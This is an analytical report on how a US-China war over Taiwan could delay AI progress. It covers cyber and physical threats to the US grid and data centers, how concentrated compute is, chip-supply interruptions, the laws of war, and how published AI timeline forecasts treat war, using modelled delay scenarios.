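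American intelligence agencies named Volt Typhoon in their 2025 threat assessment and described it as preparation for attacks "during crisis or conflict", MeriTalk reported. Their 2026 assessment did not name it. *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, a paper by the London think tank BISI, criticizes the omission for understating the danger. Montgomery (2026), a senior fellow at FDD, praises the agencies' general analysis of cyber threats but thinks they hedged on specific operations now under way.

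U.S. intelligence agencies' view of the threat from China has probably changed less than their wording. They still call China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American infrastructure, and still expect it to keep preparing access in advance. Gabbard told senators in March that China and other adversaries break into infrastructure partly to "create options for future disruption", which leaves open whether China would use those options (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026).

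### How long a cyberattack could cut the power

An attacker with access to a utility's network may still be unable to cause a long blackout. The Department of Defense estimates that China could cause, at a minimum, local disruptions lasting days to weeks, citing a natural gas pipeline as an example. This lower limit is the only public official estimate of duration. The intelligence agencies' phrase "significant but recoverable disruptions" refers only to transportation.

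Past incidents were mostly short:

| Incident | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on Ukrainian utilities, 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to six hours |
| Cyberattack on Kyiv's grid, 2016 | Part of the city lost power | About an hour |
| Ransomware at Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | The company shut its main fuel pipeline as a precaution | Five days |
| Faulty software update by the security company CrowdStrike, 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed | About a week for most |

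Utilities can often run equipment by hand when their computers fail, and they regularly restore power after storms. Intruders may also lose their access before a war, because defenders keep looking for them. The U.S. Intelligence Community reported that in March, during this year's war with Iran, a group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company. If true, this was serious for the company, but it was not an attack on the grid.

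None of these cases involved a country with China's resources attacking many American utilities at once. Repair crews that can fix one region in days might need much longer if several regions failed together, and the attackers could strike again during the repairs. Damaged heavy equipment would also take longer to fix than crashed computers. Gabbard expects AI to make both attackers and defenders faster, which makes the record from 2015 and 2016 a weaker guide. Outages of days to a few weeks still look most likely, with a small chance of much longer ones.

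Hackers could also attack the data centers' own systems. Epoch AI found that five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a failure in one company's management software could stop chips at many sites at once, as the CrowdStrike accident did with ordinary computers. The chips would probably survive, so this outage too would usually last days or weeks.

### Missiles, sabotage and drones

China can now hit part of the continental United States with a conventional missile. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that China's DF-27 has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers, which covers Hawaii, Alaska and part of the mainland. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report* identifies that part as the Northwest. It also quotes Erickson, a professor at the US Naval War College, as saying China is the first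 country publicly known to have put a conventional intercontinental missile into service.

None of the five largest AI data centers is in the Northwest. China would also have other uses for its longest-range missiles, since one version of the DF-27 can attack ships, and Hawaii and Alaska have important military bases. For now, the DF-27 therefore threatens American forces in the Pacific more than it threatens AI.

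The U.S. Intelligence Community expects the number of foreign missiles that can reach the United States to rise from more than 3,000 today to more than 16,000 by 2035. That total includes nuclear and conventional missiles from several countries, including Russia and North Korea, so it doesn't show how many conventional missiles China could fire. The agencies also expect China and others to combine advanced missiles with cheap drones to overload American defenses.

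Saboteurs could attack the US power grid or data centers without long-range missiles. In 2013 gunfire damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took almost a month. In 2022 gunfire at two substations in North Carolina left about 45,000 customers without electricity, some of them for four days. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to damage bombers at several air bases, some of them thousands of kilometers from the front.

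American agencies have published much less about Chinese plans for physical sabotage than about Chinese hacking. The U.S. Intelligence Community observes only that many countries have become more willing to use deniable methods, including sabotage. Small attacks could do lasting damage to a data center, as the Iranian drone strikes did to Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

### How much AI compute a few sites hold

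The largest AI data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts at 1.475 million H100-equivalents in late November 2026. The next four are Stargate Abilene, New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta. The five total about 4.85 million H100-equivalents.

If the world has bought almost 50 million H100-equivalents so far, as extrapolated earlier, and chips go into service three months after they are sold, about 38 million are running.

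| | H100-equivalents | Share of all AI compute sold | Share of AI compute running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site | 1.48 million | 3% | 4% |
| Five largest sites | 4.85 million | 10% | 13% |

If installation takes two quarters instead of one, the shares in the last column rise to 5% and 16%. In either case, disabling a few buildings could not stop most of the world's AI.

Frontier developers depend on these sites much more heavily than the rest of the AI industry. All five sites serve one or more of the five leading American developers, which used about 38% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If that share has not changed, the five sites provide roughly a third of those developers' compute. The fraction is probably somewhat lower, because the developers' share has likely grown this year. Losing a third of their compute would set the developers back four or five months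 at their usual rate of growth, unless they could rent chips elsewhere.

Compute may become more concentrated at the largest sites. Epoch AI found in June that the compute at the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, while the world's stock grows about 2.6-fold. Companies' construction plans suggest less change. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site planned for the beginning of 2028, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents. If the world's stock keeps growing at its recent rate, Hyperion would hold between 3% and 4% of it, about the same share as Colossus 2 holds today.

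A single data center can also include several buildings. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about ten kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, so a strike on one building could leave the others working. The American data centers in its database are spread across all three of the large, mostly separate grids that serve the continental United States. A blackout in one region could stop many AI chips, but a large number elsewhere in the country would keep running.

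### Outages of days and outages of months

Most data centers have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators with fuel for a day or two. Some AI companies have bought less backup power for their newer accelerators, because they can save a training run regularly and continue it when the power returns. Companies tend to give more protection to chips that serve customers, because interrupting a service in use does more immediate harm than pausing a training run.

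Diesel can't keep the largest sites running for long. A one-gigawatt data center would burn about 1.7 million gallons a day, close to 200 tanker trucks' worth. Some AI sites have their own gas turbines, which protect them from a grid failure but not from a loss of pipeline gas. In a long emergency, hospitals and water plants would have a better claim to fuel and electricity than a training run. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires new large users, including data centers, to accept power cuts when the grid is close to failing.

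The length of an outage depends mainly on whether heavy equipment survives. Operators can restart an undamaged grid within hours or days, but large power transformers are slow to replace because manufacturers build most of them to order and each can weigh several hundred tons. In 2024, American utilities were waiting about one and a half to four years for new ones. A war in Asia could lengthen the wait, since the United States imports most of its large transformers and South Korea is an important supplier.

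Utilities can sometimes restore power without waiting for a new transformer, because they keep some spares, share them in emergencies and can often route power around a damaged substation. In a 2012 trial, the Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved specially designed spare transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them working in less than a week. However, the trial replaced one unit at a time, with everything prepared in advance. If an attack ruined dozens of large transformers, the spares could run out and some areas might wait months or longer for replacements.

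Russia has attacked Ukraine's power grid with missiles and drones since October 2022, and in the spring of 2024 alone it destroyed or damaged about nine gigawatts of generating capacity. Ukrainians have had long rolling blackouts, but engineers have kept the national grid working with repairs and donated equipment. The United States has a far larger grid, and China would find it much harder to keep up such attacks across the Pacific. A national blackout lasting months is therefore very unlikely without a nuclear attack, though a regional one is possible.

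The following examples compare outages with physical destruction. Lost computing time is measured in days of the world's total AI compute, without accounting for growth. Half of American AI compute is 36% of the world's total.

| Event | Share of world AI compute lost | Computing time lost | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of American AI compute without power for two weeks | 36% | 5 days | Nearly all chips restart |
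| Half of American AI compute without power for six months | 36% | 66 days | Most chips restart |
| Five largest sites destroyed | 13% | 47 days in the first year | Chips stay lost until replacements arrive |

Even a huge blackout would do little harm to AI progress if it ended within two weeks. A six-month blackout would slow AI progress more in the first year than the loss of the five largest data centers, but most of the chips would still be there when the power came back.

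Losing the sites would do more harm if few new chips were arriving. In peacetime, new deliveries could replace a loss of 13% of the world's compute in about a month and a half. If deliveries fell to a tenth of that rate, it would take about 15 months. The owners would also have to rebuild the data halls and their power and cooling systems, and transformers could be among the slowest parts to get.

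### Whether either side would strike the other's homeland

The risk of nuclear war is the main reason to expect restraint. A radar operator who sees a long-range missile coming cannot tell whether it carries a nuclear warhead. China is building a system that would let it launch its own nuclear missiles before incoming ones land. According to the Department of Defense, China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three or four minutes. Such a system leaves leaders very little time to find out that an attack is conventional.

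China also has practical reasons to hold back. Under its strategy, commanders should moderate escalation and keep a war short. An attack that killed American civilians might increase public support for the war, as Pearl Harbor did, rather than weaken it as intended. Beijing might also keep its access to American infrastructure in reserve, because threatening a blackout could be more useful than causing one, and China would lose much of that access by using it.

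American commanders would have strong military reasons to attack the ports, airfields and missile units that China would use against Taiwan, many of which are on the Chinese mainland, and players did attack the mainland in two of the CSIS blockade games. Chinese leaders could then regard attacks on the American mainland as a fair response. The Department of Defense believes China is growing more confident about escalating with conventional weapons, and cites Chinese military texts that describe precision strikes far outside the combat zone as acceptable.

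China's nuclear policy could also be misunderstood. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but the department's analysts think it increasingly wants its arsenal to deter conventional intervention as well as nuclear attack. American leaders might therefore doubt the promise in a war over Taiwan.

The CSIS invasion games and the Bloomberg Economics scenarios both exclude attacks on the continental United States, so they provide no evidence of how likely such attacks are. Other public evidence suggests that if the United States joined the war, some Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure would be likely. Sabotage is less likely but possible, especially if the war dragged on. Missile strikes on the mainland look unlikely unless the war had already escalated greatly.

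American attacks on Chinese data centers would matter much less for frontier AI worldwide, because China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute. One of its largest AI sites, Huawei's Horinger data center, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

### Whether data centers would count as military targets

Under the laws of war, a civilian building becomes a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The attacker must also weigh that advantage against the expected harm to civilians. China has joined the treaty that contains this rule. The United States has not, but it accepts a broader version of the rule that also covers industries that sustain an enemy's ability to fight. China could cite that broader version to justify attacks on American AI companies.

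A data center that ran targeting software for American forces would probably qualify as a military objective. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, armed forces have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. Iran said it attacked Amazon's data centers because the company supported the American military. A cloud site can serve the armed forces, hospitals and banks at the same time, which makes the expected harm to civilians harder to judge.

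China would have less reason to attack a site that trains future models, because a model that won't be ready until next year cannot affect a short war. Destroying the site would not remove models already trained there, because the company can run copies elsewhere. In a short war, China would gain more by attacking ports, fuel depots and military communications.

The case for attacking training sites would be stronger in a long war, when new models could affect the outcome, or if one country seemed close to a decisive lead in AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that rival states would sabotage any AI project that threatened to give one of them dominance, starting with cyberattacks and moving to strikes on data centers if necessary. They expected this threat to discourage reckless projects. It would work only if governments could tell how advanced a rival's project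 was, and companies could weaken it by spreading their work over many sites. Still, China may have reason to attack the most advanced AI data centers even if they do nothing for the American military.

Legal limits alone would not protect the grid. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Russian commanders over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system, but the strikes continued. Fear of retaliation is likely to restrain China and the United States more than the law does.

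### Nuclear war

China had a little over 600 nuclear warheads at the end of 2024 and is on course to have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to the Department of Defense. The United States has several thousand. China is probably developing weapons with yields below ten kilotons, which might make a limited nuclear attack seem easier to control than it would be.

Even a small nuclear exchange could kill millions of people, and a large one could destroy the United States and China as functioning societies. Which chips, power stations and researchers survived would depend on where the warheads fell, so estimates of AI delay in months or years would mean little.

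## How duration, geography and homeland damage change the result

The conflicts described so far differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most for AI. Changing one variable at a time in the delay formula for the installed stock helps separate the effects. The inputs are round numbers, so the results below are illustrations and not forecasts.

In every case, the stock of installed chips starts at 1 and would normally grow 2.6-fold a year. Chip plants do not expand while production is interrupted, so they resume at their old level of output. The third column gives each year's deliveries as a share of the additions planned for the first year.

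| Conflict | Length of interruption | New chips that arrive | Chips destroyed in the US, as a share of the world's | Stock at the end | Normal stock | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant war | 1 year | 95% | None | 2.52 | 2.6 | Under two weeks |
| Six-month blockade, three-month restart | 9 months | None | None | 1.00 | 2.05 | 9 months |
| War around Taiwan | 1 year | 10% | None | 1.16 | 2.6 | 10 months |
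| War around Taiwan, with homeland damage | 1 year | 10% | 10% | 1.06 | 2.6 | 11 months |
| War that also closes South Korea and Japan | 1 year | None | None | 1.00 | 2.6 | 12 months |
| Long war around Taiwan | 3 years | 10% | None | 1.48 | 17.6 | 31 months |
| Long war that also closes South Korea and Japan, with homeland damage | 3 years | None | 10% | 0.90 | 17.6 | 37 months |

### One variable at a time

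In the blockade, no chips arrive for nine months, so AI compute falls nine months behind. If a tenth of the usual number still got through, the delay would be slightly under eight months.

The long war around Taiwan lasts four times as long as that interruption. Plants elsewhere add 0.16 to the stock each year, a tenth of the 1.6 planned for the first year. The stock therefore takes three years to reach 1.48 instead of about five months, a delay of about 2.6 years. As a rough rule, the delay equals the length of the interruption minus a few months for the chips that still arrive.

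The shortfall in compute grows much faster than the delay. At the end of the blockade case, AI developers have about half the compute they expected, and after the long war they have a twelfth.

Geography matters mainly because some places make things that AI companies cannot buy elsewhere. In the table, a distant war is assumed to stop 5% of deliveries, which is probably more than the war with Iran did, and the delay is still under two weeks. If the war is over Taiwan, the delay is ten months. Cutting off South Korea and Japan as well adds only two months in the first year, because few chips are still arriving.

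That two-month difference will grow as plants open outside Taiwan. At the upper estimate given earlier for 2030, a one-year war around Taiwan would delay AI compute by only seven months, but still by 12 months if the war also stopped South Korea's memory exports.

A war in Korea alone could do almost as much harm as one around Taiwan. If Micron could supply memory for only a fifth of the world's accelerators, AI compute would end the year more than eight months behind, even with every plant in Taiwan working.

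Homeland damage has the smallest effect of the three when it happens alone. Losing 10% of the world's AI chips, a little less than the five largest American data centers hold, undoes about 1.3 months of normal growth. The companies that own those chips would be set back by more than this average.

### How the variables interact

How long the loss of 10% of the stock keeps AI behind depends on how many new chips arrive afterward:

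| Deliveries after the attack | Extra delay at once | Extra delay after one year | Extra delay after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.3 months | 0.5 months | 2 days |
| 10% of the first year's plan | 1.3 months | 1.1 months | 0.9 months |
| None | 1.3 months | 1.3 months | 1.3 months |

If only a tenth of the planned chips arrived, replacing the destroyed ones alone would take about seven and a half months. Homeland damage could also reduce deliveries directly. If saboteurs shut down TSMC's fab in Arizona, American companies would lose one of their few sources of processors outside Taiwan.

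A wider war can also lengthen the interruption, because AI developers have to wait for the slowest stage of production. Suppose the fighting lasts six months and Taiwan's plants need three months to restart, but damaged memory plants in South Korea need nine. New accelerators would then arrive after 15 months instead of nine.

A long war gives the fighting more time to spread and hackers and saboteurs more time to do damage, so the worst values of all three variables are likely to occur together. The last case in the first table combines them and results in a delay of 37 months. If 9% of the surviving chips also failed each year, the delay would be about 41 months. Most of that delay would still come from three years without Taiwan's chips.

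### Estimates of how war would affect AI timelines

AI forecasters have seldom quantified the effect of a war. Traders on the Manifold market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* gave an 18% chance that more military research would outweigh the damage to the chip supply. This figure deserves little weight because they used play money and there were apparently only 15 of them. The question would also be hard to settle, because nobody could observe how fast AI would have advanced without the war.

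Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a more detailed estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay contest entry. They define transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past 2042 at about 75%, which gives a 30% chance of both. Their main reason for expecting a delay is that AI developers would lose TSMC's chips, and moving production to Samsung, Intel or TSMC's own plants in Arizona would take years.

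Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 30% is the chance of missing a deadline, so it is a poor guide to the length of the delay. A war that delayed AI by 2.6 years would change this forecast only if AI would otherwise have arrived in the last 2.6 years before the deadline. They advise readers who expect AGI within five to ten years to use lower odds. If the risk of war is the same every year, a 40% chance of war by 2042 is only about a 12% chance over five years.

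AI progress since 2023 has made the paper's overall forecast look much too low. That progress also weakens the 75% figure, because if AI is due earlier, its development has more time to recover from a war before 2043.

Commenters on the forum version, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, also objected that much chip production might be outside Taiwan in the world the paper considers. The paper estimates the risk of war for a world otherwise on course for transformative AGI, and its other steps assume that such a world has greatly expanded chip production. The authors conceded that today's geography might have influenced their odds too much. The objection is only half right so far, because production of AI chips has grown enormously but still depends on Taiwan.

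One commenter also objected that the paper counts extreme events that slow AI but not ones that speed it up. Adding three events that speed AI up, each with a 5% chance, would raise the paper's estimate from 0.4% to about 14%. The authors called it "very reasonable" to include them.

Another commenter gave about a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. The commenter thought the chance would be higher if the war began by about 2030 and near zero if it began in 2041, but didn't explain why. This pattern fits the evidence from the Second World War, when most of the civilian benefit of military research came years later. A war in 2030 would leave more than a decade for new chip plants and wartime research to produce results.

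### Whether Samsung and Intel could replace TSMC

Some readers thought the paper overstated TSMC's importance. In 2023 Samsung seemed to be about one generation behind TSMC and Intel about two, and Nvidia had recently used Samsung to make some of its GPUs. But those were mainly gaming chips, and TSMC made the A100, Nvidia's main AI chip of the same generation.

Switching would take time even if Samsung's technology were good enough. Nvidia would have to adapt its chip designs and buy capacity that Samsung had already promised to other customers, and Samsung would need new masks, the templates used to print a chip's patterns. TSMC's other customers would also be trying to switch, so Samsung would need more plants. Investors might hesitate to pay for them without knowing whether the war would spread or end within months.

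Switching from TSMC to other chipmakers has become easier in some ways since 2023. AI companies can now outbid phone makers for production capacity, and Intel has a large advanced plant in Arizona. But switching helps only if Samsung and Intel have capacity that AI isn't already using. If Nvidia fills their best production lines in peacetime because TSMC has no room, those lines can't replace the TSMC output lost in a war. The possibility of switching is a good reason to expect AI progress to recover after a few years, but it wouldn't prevent a long delay.

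*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* includes two very different estimates: 20 months for rivals to catch up with TSMC, and, from a discussion it cites, a fall in world microprocessor production to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". Like the other very long estimates, the second assumes the loss of Taiwan's engineers. It is hard to reconcile with the advanced plants already operating in South Korea and the United States, though these also need some supplies from Taiwan.

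### Forecasts that leave war out

The same post argues that AI forecasters usually treat a war over Taiwan as a reaction to AI. For example, in the fictional *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, China brings forward an invasion to late 2026 because it lacks the compute to keep up with an American company. A real war could begin for reasons unrelated to AI, and before either government took advanced AI seriously. The post therefore recommends that forecasters say when they exclude war, and publish separate forecasts that assume a war.

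The best-known AI forecasts of 2026 do not account for war. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI companies will have an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the group's forecasts now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes delays from war.

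In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He assumes "nothing catastrophic like a nuclear war" happens.

Existing work could help forecast AI progress during a war. *Long list of AI questions* suggests estimating how much less training compute a dollar would buy one, two, five and ten years after an invasion. That would be useful, although a price can't show how many chips are missing if most buyers can't get any. Whitfill and colleagues offer a web tool that forecasts AI's time horizon from any path of compute, and the AI Futures Project's latest model can simulate policies that reduce developers' compute. Either could estimate the effect of the interruptions above, but neither team has published such a forecast.

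### War before or after AI can do its own research

A chip shortage might affect AI progress differently once AI systems do most of the research. An amateur simulation, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, assumes that an invasion cuts the flow of new chips to American AI companies by a factor of 12 to 18. In one version, the speed of progress rises with the square root of compute. In the other, it rises in direct proportion to compute, because the researchers are AI systems that run on chips, so more chips mean more researchers.

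The simulation's invasion dates, March and November 2026, have passed, so its results are out of date, but the comparison is still useful. After a year without deliveries, the world would have 38% of the compute otherwise expected. Progress would run at 62% of its expected speed under the square-root rule and at 38% under the proportional one. By this reasoning, losing Taiwan's chips would slow progress more after AI takes over research than before.

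Anyone who expects a software-only singularity would draw the opposite conclusion. Alexander thinks that nobody knows what happens when research talent far exceeds compute, and that self-improvement could either "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical".

Kokotajlo's estimates give a rough idea of when this might start to matter. In mid-2026 Kokotajlo thought AI was making programmers at AI companies about twice as fast, and that the gain over their unaided speed was doubling every five months. An automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup, or a gain of 19. Reaching that from a gain of 1 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028. The starting speedup is very uncertain. Kokotajlo's lower bound is 4%, while Anthropic's employees estimated a fourfold speedup in an April survey.

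Suppose a war started this winter and stopped nearly all new chips for a year. If it delayed AI capabilities by eight to twelve months, the automated coder would arrive around the start of 2029. If the same war started in mid-2028, the world would have about four times as many chips as it has now and the automated coder would already exist, so the war could slow only later advances.

Milestones that are already close would also be delayed the least. In the long war around Taiwan, AI that needs 10% more compute than developers had at the start would come about six months late, while AI that needs 48% more would come 31 months late. A war that began just before AI could do its own research might therefore delay that milestone by only a few months, especially if developers took compute from other uses.

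The loss of Taiwan's plants could also slow progress after that step. Eli Lifland, another AI Futures Project forecaster, expects faster progress partly because AI would also automate the design and production of chips. Much of the gain from that automation would disappear if the most advanced plants were closed.

War deserves more weight the later one expects such AI to arrive. Forecasters on casens's Metaculus question put the chance of a full-scale invasion at 10% for 2028, so if Kokotajlo's date is right, the automated coder will probably come first. Alexander's median for broader AI is 2034, which would leave several more years in which a war could start.

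These probabilities are not independent, because American progress in AI could make China more likely to attack, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue in Lawfare. A war that started for this reason would come just as AI was about to automate AI research, and chip plants and data centers would be obvious targets. An attack meant to stop American AI could destroy far more than the 10% of chips assumed above, when few replacements were arriving.
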